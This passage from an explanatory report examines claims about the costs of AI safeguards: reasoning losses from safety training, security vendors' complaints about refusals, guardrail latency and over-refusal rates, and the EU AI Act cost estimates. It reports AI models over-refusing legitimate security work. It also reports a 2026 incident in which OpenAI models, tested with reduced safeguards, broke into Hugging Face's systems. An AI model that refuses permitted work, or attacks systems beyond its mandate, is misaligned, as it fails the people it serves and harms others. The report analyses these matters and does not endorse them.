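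*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports the smallest losses. The researchers trained models on safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge at the same time. Each training step makes small changes to a model's parameters. If a change that improves safety would harm reasoning, their method removes the conflicting part. For example, if a safety step would raise one parameter by 1 and lower another by 1, and reasoning improves only when the second rises, the method keeps the increase and cancels the decrease. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for infinitely small steps.

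The table gives average scores, in per cent, before and after safety training. Each study used its own set of tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
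| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 65.5 | 61.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | STAR-1 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the tax, but some results got worse, which the averages don't show. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. It also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, though adding harmless examples to the training reduced this. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU.

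The comparison also favours the new method, because its models practised mathematics and coding during the safety training and the original models got no extra practice. When Sun and colleagues left the practice out, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse in both subjects. Gains from the practice may therefore be hiding some of the tax. A fairer test would give the original model the same practice without the safety training.

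By late 2026, experiments had shown that the developers' claim was true of crude safety training, which could cut a reasoning model's scores by half or more, but not of safety training in general. The experiments all used open models, so they can't establish what happened to GPT-4 in 2023.

### No recorded path to lawmakers

None of these posts, papers and articles describes a lawmaker, official or lobbyist using the claim that safety training weakens models. The closest is 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, which reports that the venture capital firm backed uncensored models, but funding them doesn't show that the firm made this argument to politicians.

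Press coverage of uncensored models also focused on issues other than performance. In July 2023 the New York Times reported on chatbots that independent programmers had released without the large companies' guardrails. The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, mentioned fears of child pornography, hate and lies in its summary of the coverage, and asked what anyone can do about them given the role of free speech in the United States. A politician who followed that coverage would have heard uncensored models described as a danger or a free-speech question. Without evidence that an official repeated the claim that safety training weakens models, or that a draft law changed to match it, there is no basis for crediting the forums with any effect on regulation.

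## How vendors use the cost of safeguards to sell products

Hobbyists who complained about models' refusals posted uncensored models on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them. By 2026, companies were using the same complaint to sell products. Other firms were selling guardrails that they said were faster than their rivals', or help with laws that they described as expensive to obey. All of these companies have a commercial reason to talk about the cost of safeguards, so their figures need checking, but some are accurate.

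### Three sales pitches

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security professionals that the company had trained to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI tested it on requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login or gaining extra privileges on a system. The new model completed 95.0 per cent of them, compared with 57.3 per cent for its predecessor and 1.5 per cent for the standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

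The requests would help an attacker as much as a defender, and a model may be right to refuse them from a stranger, so these figures don't measure over-refusal. Approved defenders can also use GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's usual filters, but that version completed only 2.0 per cent, because the model's own training was enough to make it refuse nearly everything in the test. The more permissive model, however, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed the lower score to the permissive model's shorter reports.

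Smaller security firms advertise their access to such models. NopSec tells customers that its platform can work without "unnecessary interruptions" because Anthropic has vetted the company. Reclaim Security advertises that it was accepted into the same Anthropic programme.

Companies that sell guardrails have to persuade customers that their own product has few drawbacks. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues, who all worked for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, compared 22 guardrail set-ups. They praised the "minimal latency" of Enkrypt's own guardrail, which took 0.053 seconds to check a request, against 0.197 for Amazon's filter and 0.259 for OpenAI's. They also praised a second Enkrypt filter, iad-v3. The company's researchers had built at least three of the five sets of attacks in the test. On one of these, which used very long prompts, Enkrypt's main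 filter scored a perfect 1.000, and the next best scored 0.840.

Compliance firms gain when breaking the law looks even more expensive than obeying it. In a guide based on 2026 rates, Standard Intelligence puts the first year of compliance with the EU AI Act at €350,000 to €2.88 million and calls the spending "an insurance premium". For a company with ten high-risk systems and a turnover of €500 million, it compares a yearly cost of about €1 million with a maximum fine of €15 million, but leaves out how likely the fine is. On those figures, the spending pays for itself only if the chance of the maximum fine is above about 7 per cent a year. Standard Intelligence estimates that a typical first fine would be at most €5 million, and for a fine of that size the chance would have to be above about 20 per cent. A company may have good reasons to comply besides avoiding fines, including its legal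 duty to do so.

### The "safety penalty"

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, made a more detailed case against refusals. It used the term "safety penalty" for the time security teams lose when guardrails designed for the general public block legitimate work.

Talos notes that most security teams can't afford to build or run a top model, so they rent one from a few providers. The rented model may refuse to decode a piece of malware or explain how an attack works. An analyst then has to do the job by hand, and during a live attack the delay helps the attacker. Attackers can avoid these refusals by choosing open-weight models with few restrictions, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Talos accepts that guardrails were a reasonable tradeoff while the rented models were far more capable, but thinks open-weight models have now closed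 most of the gap.

Talos therefore wants security teams to control their own safeguards. They could run a model themselves or rent computing capacity for one of their choice from services such as Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. They could also send refused requests automatically to a less restricted model, or share such a model with other firms in their industry. Talos describes the drawbacks of each option, including the cost of hardware and the difficulty of agreeing on rules for a shared model.

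The main evidence is a single incident in July 2026, when an AI system broke into Hugging Face's computers. Talos reports that Hugging Face's usual hosted model refused to help investigate. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and Talos says the switch delayed the company's response.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the refusals. Staff had to submit records of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The failed attempts must have taken time, but Hugging Face doesn't report a delay. It says AI let it do in hours work that usually takes days, and that using its own model also kept sensitive data in-house. Hugging Face advised other companies to have such a model ready before an incident, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

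The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with reduced refusals and without its usual filters (OpenAI, 2026). Talos mentions that OpenAI had removed the guardrails, but uses the incident only to show the harm done by refusals. The incident is at least as good an example of what can happen without safeguards.

Talos advises companies to measure how often their models refuse, but gives no refusal rates of its own. Other security researchers have described the same problem. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that the model refused even to read a blog post if the subject was close to cybersecurity, according to SC Media. Anthropic called the guardrails "still stricter than would be ideal". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed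 routine defensive tasks to an older model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but that figure covers all users, most of whom don't work in security.

The claim that attackers lose nothing is harder to defend. Talos says that state-backed hackers moved to models of their own after AI companies banned them. They had presumably used the hosted models because those were better or more convenient, so they lost that advantage when they moved. Talos also doesn't discuss less skilled attackers, who may not know how to run a model themselves.

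Cisco has a commercial interest that the post doesn't mention. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists Cisco among the companies that may build OpenAI's security models into their products. However, Cisco's Talos group mostly recommends models that companies control themselves, and the post doesn't advertise a Cisco product.

### Access for vetted defenders

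Talos also leaves out the AI developers' main answer to the complaint, which is to relax the safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI was already doing this before June 2026 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, whose members met fewer refusals when analysing malware. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme after the break-in. In its August announcement, OpenAI admitted that its filters "can also block legitimate defensive work" and offered approved defenders a version without them. Applicants must prove their identity and accept monitoring, because a model with fewer safeguards is more dangerous if someone misuses it or it behaves in ways nobody intended.

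Anthropic says it blocks some harmless requests on purpose. It can set a filter to pass only requests that look clearly safe, which stops more attacks but also blocks more honest users' requests. Anthropic calls these blocked but mostly harmless requests a "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its list of uses that the filters should allow includes incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, warns that the filters may still interrupt malware analysis.

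Security professionals can apply to that programme for access with fewer blocks. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, which is too slow for a team that first runs into the blocks during an attack. It may turn down organisations that it can't verify or whose main business isn't cyber defence, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Individuals can get only one of the three levels of access. Companies need separate approval to use the models in services for clients, and as of October they could not yet apply to build them into products that customers operate. Firms that don't apply early or don't qualify therefore still face the refusals that Talos describes.

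Security researchers have also taken the argument to the US government. When it restricted Fable 5, about 100 of them signed an open letter, according to The Next Web. They argued that the ban deprived defenders of the best models without removing any real risk. The government later allowed Anthropic to restore a related model, Mythos 5, to a vetted group of defenders. This gave the researchers part of what they wanted, but their letter may not have been the reason.

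### Computing cost, delay and over-refusal

Anthropic has published detailed costs for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters it trains using a written list of allowed and forbidden content. These filters mainly cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their refusal rates are weak evidence about cybersecurity filters, because legitimate and harmful requests look much more alike in cybersecurity.

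Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That rise was 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and Anthropic said it was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had refused far more.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier design with three newer ones. The table shows how much computation each uses, as a percentage of the earlier design's.

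| Design | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version adds roughly 0.8 per cent to the cost of running the model, close to the figure of about 1 per cent that Anthropic gives. The 3.5 per cent figure is its cost relative to a filter that added about 23.7 per cent. The final version cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073 per cent in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design to 0.05 per cent. The drop looks sevenfold in their comparison because they use the 0.38 per cent from 2025 as the baseline. Some of the remaining refusals were presumably correct.

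Anthropic first cut the cost substantially by having a small filter check everything and pass only about 10 per cent of traffic to a larger one, and by building the filters on newer models and running them more efficiently. It then cut the remaining cost to about an eighth by reusing work that the main model had already done. As a model writes, it produces internal numbers that represent the text, and a simple formula called a linear probe can check these for signs of danger. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a filter that needs more computation. A developer could reasonably have called this kind of guardrail expensive to run in early 2025, but that was no longer true a year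 later.

Delay varies much more between products. The table shows some of Kumar and colleagues' results, where a score of 1 is perfect. PHTest is an over-refusal benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, and SAGE is a set of attacks that Enkrypt's researchers built.

| Guardrail | Delay in seconds (PHTest and other harmless prompts) | Score on PHTest | Score on SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | 0.053 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
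| Microsoft Azure | 0.068 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.259 | 0.896 | 0.835 |
| GPT-4o | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 4.295 | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| Mistral Large | 1.341 | 0.951 | 0.961 |
| Mistral Large, told to reason first | 8.856 | 0.825 | 0.979 |

Microsoft's filter scored perfectly on the harmless prompts but let nearly all the SAGE attacks through, so an over-refusal score means little without a matching score for attacks.

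The scores also make over-refusal look rarer than it was. Kuamr and colleagues used a measure called F1. If every prompt in a test is harmless, and r is the share that the filter lets through, then:

F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

Enkrypt's score of 0.920 would therefore mean that its filter wrongly blocked about 15 per cent of the PHTest prompts. Mistral Large, when told to reason first, would have blocked about 30 per cent. PHTest is deliberately difficult, and Enkrypt's filter would have blocked only about 4 per cent of a set of ordinary requests.

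Kumar and colleagues conclude that letting less harm through must make a system less useful, slower or more prone to over-refusal. Their results support this when a company makes an existing filter stricter. All four large models they tested caught more SAGE attacks when told to reason first, but they also took longer and did worse on PHTest. But a new design can avoid the trade-off. Anthropic's final version cost less than its earlier design, refused less and was harder for attackers to bypass.

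A larger benchmark, OR-Bench, tested 32 models on 80,000 prompts. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post on tianpan.co, reports that the models that blocked harmful requests most often also tended to refuse harmless ones most often, with a correlation of 0.878 (1 would be perfect). This correlation is across different models, so it doesn't prove that making a given model safer must make it refuse harmless requests more often.

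How a model refuses affects how much the refusal annoys people. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 480 people to judge answers to requests with innocent or harmful motives. Answers that gave general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But participants liked full answers best even when the motive was harmful, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to how strict a filter should be. A deliberately vague answer would also be little use to an analyst who needs to know exactly what a piece of malware does.

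### What happens when filters are stacked

Companies often use several filters at once, for example to check requests, answers and personal data. The tianpan.co post warns that their mistakes add up. If each of n filters wrongly blocks a share p of harmless requests, and the mistakes are independent, then:

share of harmless requests that pass = (1 − p)^n

The post's example uses an assumed error rate, with each of five filters wrongly blocking 10 per cent of legitimate requests, so that only 59 per cent (0.9^5) get through. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on that rate. If each filter wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent, 99.5 per cent would get through. Anthropic's final filter refused 0.05 per cent of all traffic, a rate 200 times lower than the post's 10 per cent.

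Real filters also don't make independent mistakes. Developers often train them on similar data, so a novelist's question about poison may set off several at once. If five filters each block 10 per cent of requests, 59 per cent pass when the filters act independently, 90 per cent when they all block the same requests, and 50 per cent when they never block the same one. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate filters agreed with each other more closely than either did with a probe, although they measured this on attacks rather than harmless requests. The test of GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests overlap, since removing OpenAI's filters hardly changed how many requests the model completed because the model itself refused nearly all of them.

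The formula also assumes that any one filter can block a request. In Anthropic's system, the probe can only pass a request to a second filter, and the final decision combines both filters' scores. The probe flags about 5.5 per cent of traffic, but the system refuses only about one in 110 of those requests. Adding a filter in this way can reduce wrongful refusals.

Mistaken blocks also cluster around particular users. If an AI agent makes 100 requests to complete a task and each has an independent 0.05 per cent chance of being blocked, about 5 per cent of tasks will be blocked at least once. In practice, an agent that updates a shop's website may never be blocked, while one that analyses malware may be blocked repeatedly. The average refusal rate can therefore be low even when security teams have good reason to complain.

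## The EU AI Act and the €31 billion estimate

The dispute over the cost of the EU AI Act also arose from an average. The estimate of €31 billion over five years came from applying the cost of the Act's strictest rules to all AI, but those rules cover only a small share of AI systems. They can be expensive for the companies that make those systems and still cost little compared with everything Europe spends on AI.

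The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final version in July 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission's *AI Act* web page lists examples, including software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products. These requirements do not apply to most AI systems.

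### What the Commission's study estimated

The Commission paid for a study of the costs while preparing the draft. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led the work with the consulting firms ICF and Wavestone. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

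They estimated that these tasks would take about 343 hours a year, which comes to €10,977 at €32 an hour. A fifth of an employee's time would add €12,800, security tests €5,000 and extra data €500. The total was €29,277, or 17.22 per cent of the €170,000.

That figure may be too low. Most experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the wage for those 343 hours would raise the total to about €40,250, or 24 per cent. Renda and colleagues also left out the fees of outside lawyers, who charged between €250 and €1,600 an hour, and the income a company loses while waiting for approval.

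However, the 17 per cent includes work that companies already do. Renda and colleagues assumed that existing work could cover at most half of the cost, and used each industry's reliance on data as a rough guide to how prepared it was. On that basis, IT companies would save half the cost and transport companies about 6 per cent. As other industries caught up, the average saving would rise from about 9 per cent to 36 per cent by 2025, and the cost per system would fall to €18,629. None of these savings had been measured. Some of the expected saving also came from companies getting used to the new rules, rather than from work they would have done without a law.

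To estimate the cost for the whole EU, the team projected European spending on AI from two commercial forecasts of the world market, assuming that the EU would account for 22 per cent. In the faster-growing forecast, EU investment reached €66.3 billion in 2025, more than twice the figure in the slower one. The team also assumed that 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, but warned that the true share was unknown and would depend on the legal definition.

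### From 17 per cent to €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation used the study to attack the draft law. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also predicted that the law would cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. The Center belongs to ITIF, which Tech Monitor called a "pro-industry" think tank. The press soon repeated the figure in dollars, as in *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021), a news story that ITIF reproduced on its website. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to check who sits on a think tank's board before believing its reports. The think tank's connections are a reason to check the figure, but they don't show whether it is wrong.

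If €31 billion is 17 per cent of something, the whole is about €182 billion. Renda and colleagues' faster forecast of EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025 adds up to almost exactly that:

€182.0 billion × 17.22% = €31.3 billion

The Center had therefore applied the full cost of the high-risk rules to every AI system in Europe. CEPS suspected this in its reply that September, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), which called the result "grossly exaggerated". The 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, which the study had put at 10 per cent of the total and the Commission at 5 to 15 per cent. If 10 per cent of systems are covered, the cost falls from €31.3 billion to €3.1 billion. CEPS also objected that the Center had ignored the work that companies already do. Accounting for that work reduces the cost further, to €2.4 billion.

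The table adds up Renda and colleagues' yearly figures for the EU from 2021 to 2025. Mueller suggested the 35 per cent coverage used in some rows in reply to criticism. Conformity assessment is the check, made before a product goes on sale, that it meets the rules.

| Share of AI systems covered | Existing work deducted? | Other assumptions | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | Faster AI growth | €31.3 billion |
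| 100% | Yes | Faster AI growth | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | No | Faster AI growth | €11.0 billion |
| 35% | Yes | Faster AI growth | €8.5 billion |
| 10% | No | Faster AI growth | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | Faster AI growth | €2.4 billion |
| 10% | Yes | Faster AI growth, with conformity assessment | €4.4 billion |
| 10% | Yes | Slower AI growth | €1.0 billion |

The Center's total was about seven times the study's fullest estimate. The deduction for existing work matters much less than the share of systems covered. If the deduction had stayed at 9 per cent instead of growing, the five requirements would have cost about €2.9 billion rather than €2.4 billion with 10 per cent of systems covered.

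Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen 10 per cent arbitrarily, and that industries making up 35 per cent of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. His criticism of the 10 per cent figure was fair, because nobody had counted high-risk systems. But the 35 per cent figure covers the entire output of those industries, and the draft applied only to certain uses of AI within them. In education, for example, it covered software that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not a timetabling program. Even if 35 per cent of AI systems had been high-risk, the cost would have been €11 billion, about a third of the Center's total.

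Mueller also argued that if companies already did what the law required, there was little need for a law. The Commission answered that people's safety and rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Mueller's argument holds for a company that already complies, since the law adds neither cost nor protection there, but the law adds both at a careless company. An estimate that deducts an average amount for existing work doesn't show this difference.

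The Center's prediction of a 20 per cent fall in investment is harder to defend. With 10 per cent coverage, the full cost of compliance would equal 1.7 per cent of all investment in AI. Investors would have to cut spending by more than eleven times that amount to produce that fall.

The Center also attributed its source figures to the Commission's own impact assessment, which made them look more official than they were. CEPS pointed out that the figures came from the outside study. Others made a similar mistake with the percentage. The legal news service DataGuidance reported in a headline that compliance would cost 17 per cent of total AI investment.

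### Quality management systems and the €400,000 small firm

Mueller's best argument concerned quality management systems, a company's written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The draft law required every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Mueller says that the Center's figure includes this cost. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had such a system, so including the cost would be "misleading".

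The five requirements alone produce the €31.3 billion, so it doesn't include quality management. But Mueller was right that CEPS's totals left something out. For those totals, Renda and colleagues assumed that an outside body would examine each product, at a cost of €16,800 to €23,000. Their experts told them that such bodies rarely examine software this way, and that an audit of the company's quality management system was more realistic. That route costs far more for a company that doesn't yet have such a system. Renda and colleagues put it at €193,000 to €330,050 for a company with 100 employees and one product, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. They relied on figures from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered these figures the most realistic.

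The omitted cost could be large. At 10 per cent coverage, the study's figures imply about 107,000 high-risk systems over the five years. If one in ten came from a company that had to set up quality management from scratch, the extra cost would be roughly €2.1 billion to €3.5 billion, enough to nearly double some of the study's totals. If all of them did, it would be €21 billion to €35 billion, which is close to the Center's total, but that would require each system to come from a different company with no existing quality management.

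Mueller used the same figures to claim that a small business would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that its original numbers were different, and that the Center had probably added €330,050 and €71,400. Renda and colleagues had done the same addition in their own report, where the upper estimate for the first year is €401,450. The Center's mistake was to apply an estimate for a company with 100 employees to a small business with up to 50 employees or a turnover of €10 million.

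The study has a simple formula for smaller companies:

cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (number of employees ÷ 100)

Renda and colleagues treated half of most set-up costs, and all yearly upkeep, as fixed. The table shows first-year costs with one product. The row for 10 employees is calculated using their formula, and the other rows are their own figures.

| Company | Low estimate | High estimate |
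|---|---|---|
| 100 employees, no quality management system | €264,400 | €401,450 |
| 50 employees, no quality management system | €216,000 | €319,000 |
| 10 employees, no quality management system | €177,000 | €252,000 |
| 50 employees, system already in place | €159,000 | €202,000 |

The smallest company would pay more than six times as much per employee as the largest. The claim that the law could keep small companies out of the market therefore has much better support than the €31 billion estimate, but only for small companies that sell high-risk systems.

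The Commission, by contrast, understated the cost. An official told Tech Monitor that companies with a quality management system would have no extra costs, but the study's estimate for a company with 50 employees is at least €159,000. That includes €62,400 for an employee to run the system, which Renda and colleagues elsewhere describe as normal spending for such a company. Without that expense, the cost would still be about €97,000 to €140,000.

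The Center also said that €400,000 would take about 40 per cent of the small company's profits, which implies a profit of €1 million. The study's upper figure for a company with 50 employees, €319,000, would take 32 per cent of that profit. Most of the €319,000 is a one-off expense, and upkeep in later years would take about 7 per cent.

At least one member of the European Parliament used the evidence on small companies. Voss (2022) quoted the study's warnings that the upfront cost might deter small firms and that the share of high-risk systems was unknown. This is direct evidence that the cost argument reached Parliament, although Voss drew it from the study's caveats rather than the Center's total.

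### The figure's return in 2026

By March 2026 the EU was negotiating a delay to the high-risk duties, which were due to start that August. On 13 March The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, published *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the trade group DIGITALEUROPE. The €31 billion figure appears only in the headline, which an editor may have written. The five years covered by the forecast had ended in 2025, before any company had to meet a high-risk duty. Some companies had no doubt spent money preparing, but the forecast had assumed that the rules would apply from 2022.

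In the article, Bonefeld-Dahl put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. That figure comes from DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025), which credits the CEPS study and assumes 10 per cent coverage. In the study, €3.3 billion is the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. The matching figure for the EU is €726 million, or €1.45 billion with conformity assessment. DIGITALEUROPE presented the global figure as part of the burden on Europe, which made the cost of the requirements look four and a half times as high.

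The day before the article appeared, industry groups also wrote to the EU's lawmakers. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) warned that a small or mid-sized company could pay €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The first number is the study's upper estimate for a company with 50 employees and no quality management system. The second is more than double the study's €71,400 for upkeep. Adding the yearly €29,277 for the five requirements would raise the study's figure to only about €101,000.

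The groups also gave a higher initial cost of €600,000, from a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. According to Bonefeld-Dahl's notes, this consists of €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. About two-thirds of the "initial" cost is therefore yearly spending. The estimate was also made before the technical standards for high-risk systems were ready, so companies could only guess what certification would involve. *Making digital regulation work*, an article about the study, warns that badly designed standards could lock companies into "costly, perennial compliance efforts".

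Bonefeld-Dahl repeated two more of the Center's numbers without naming it: the loss of up to 40 per cent of a small company's profits and the 20 per cent fall in AI investment. A more persuasive example comes from a factory where animals kept setting off the safety barriers at night and stopping production. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could distinguish people from other objects, but abandoned it after looking at the AI Act's requirements for documents, tests and monitoring. Bonefeld-Dahl doesn't name the company, so nobody can check the story. Abandoned products may still be a serious loss that no compliance table includes, like the apps that nobody launched after the GDPR. But there is a reason to test such a camera, since it could leave a dangerous machine running if it mistook a worker for an animal.

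### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a single package of changes to existing rules. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, shortly before the main duties for high-risk AI systems would have started, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

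| Rule | Earlier start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and exam scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

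The high-risk uses are in Annex III of the Act and the products in Annex I. Member states also got until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision.

Besides the delay, the omnibus changed how the AI Act applies to some products. Manufacturers of machinery no longer have to follow the Act directly. Instead, the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation. For medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, it can limit the AI Act where another law already has similar requirements for AI. It must also publish guidance to help the makers of such products comply with as little burden as possible. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes these changes.

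Lawmakers also added restrictions. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, including apps that remove clothes from photos, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies got more time to start marking AI-generated content than the original Act allowed, but less than the six-month grace period the Commission had proposed. EUbusiness reports that lawmakers cut this period to three months, although the dates in the law give companies four. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because the omnibus rolled back nothing that was already in force.

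### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

Late technical standards are the best-documented reason for the delay. Standards turn broad legal duties into specific steps, and the law presumes that a company which follows them complies. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that the Parliament's research service updated that month. The standard covers quality management, whose cost Mueller and the Commission had argued about five years earlier.

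Late standards and high costs are overlapping explanations. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal text of the omnibus, lawmakers wrote that missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself how much testing is enough, and may have to redo the work later. A shortage of inspectors could add to the delay. In *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), the trade group DIGITALEUROPE cited a forecast that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to apply to assess AI under the new law.

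The Commission was also loosening rules in many other fields. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in a September 2024 report on Europe's economy that the EU needed simpler and more consistent rules. According to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), the Commission proposed about a dozen omnibus laws from February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence. Forecasts about AI can't explain a programme that broad, so the Commission might well have included the AI Act even without an estimate for AI.

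The evidence for American influence is weaker. The US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. In the preface to a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Asena Soydaş linked the debate to "rising geopolitical pressure" and to events across the Atlantic. These statements show that the pressure existed, but not that it changed any of the Act's dates or clauses.

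Parts of the final law match industry's requests. In October 2025, a month before the Commission's proposal, the European AI Forum, an industry group, used its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) to ask for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months. The delays of 16 and 12 months fall within that range. DIGITALEUROPE had asked the EU to regulate AI in products such as machinery, medical devices and radio equipment through the laws for each type of product. Machinery makers got this, while the other industries on its list got at most a way to remove overlaps. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the EU to wait until at least 12 months after the standards were out before applying the rules, and to abolish the registration of AI systems. Lawmakers set fixed dates instead. They also ignored the March request to pass the delay as a separate law.

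Late standards could have caused the delay without any lobbying, but they explain the treatment of machinery less well. The machinery industry's argument about paying twice for similar checks probably had some effect, since lawmakers gave the industry almost exactly what it had asked for. The €31 billion estimate is a much less likely cause, because Commission officials had publicly rejected it in 2021 and the headline that revived it appeared four months after they had proposed the omnibus.

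The Commission's own savings claims are modest by comparison. Its *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole package, which also covers data and cybersecurity, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Based on Renda and colleagues' figures for 2025, one year without any of the high-risk duties would save companies in the EU about €1.5 billion.

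### What companies and critics said

Companies' complaints about the Act went beyond trade groups' forecasts. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers spoke to small and large companies in industries such as banking, healthcare and car making, and to civil society groups.

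Most participants supported the Act's aims, and companies generally accepted stricter rules for riskier systems in principle. They complained that they couldn't tell which systems were high-risk, that several laws required similar documents, and that standards and official guidance were late. Some interview themes support the industry's warnings, including longer development times, hesitant investors and companies that avoid high-risk products. Others fit them less well. Participants described compliance as a possible competitive advantage, and they also raised "calculated non-compliance", which would make the law's real cost lower than any forecast that assumes everyone obeys.

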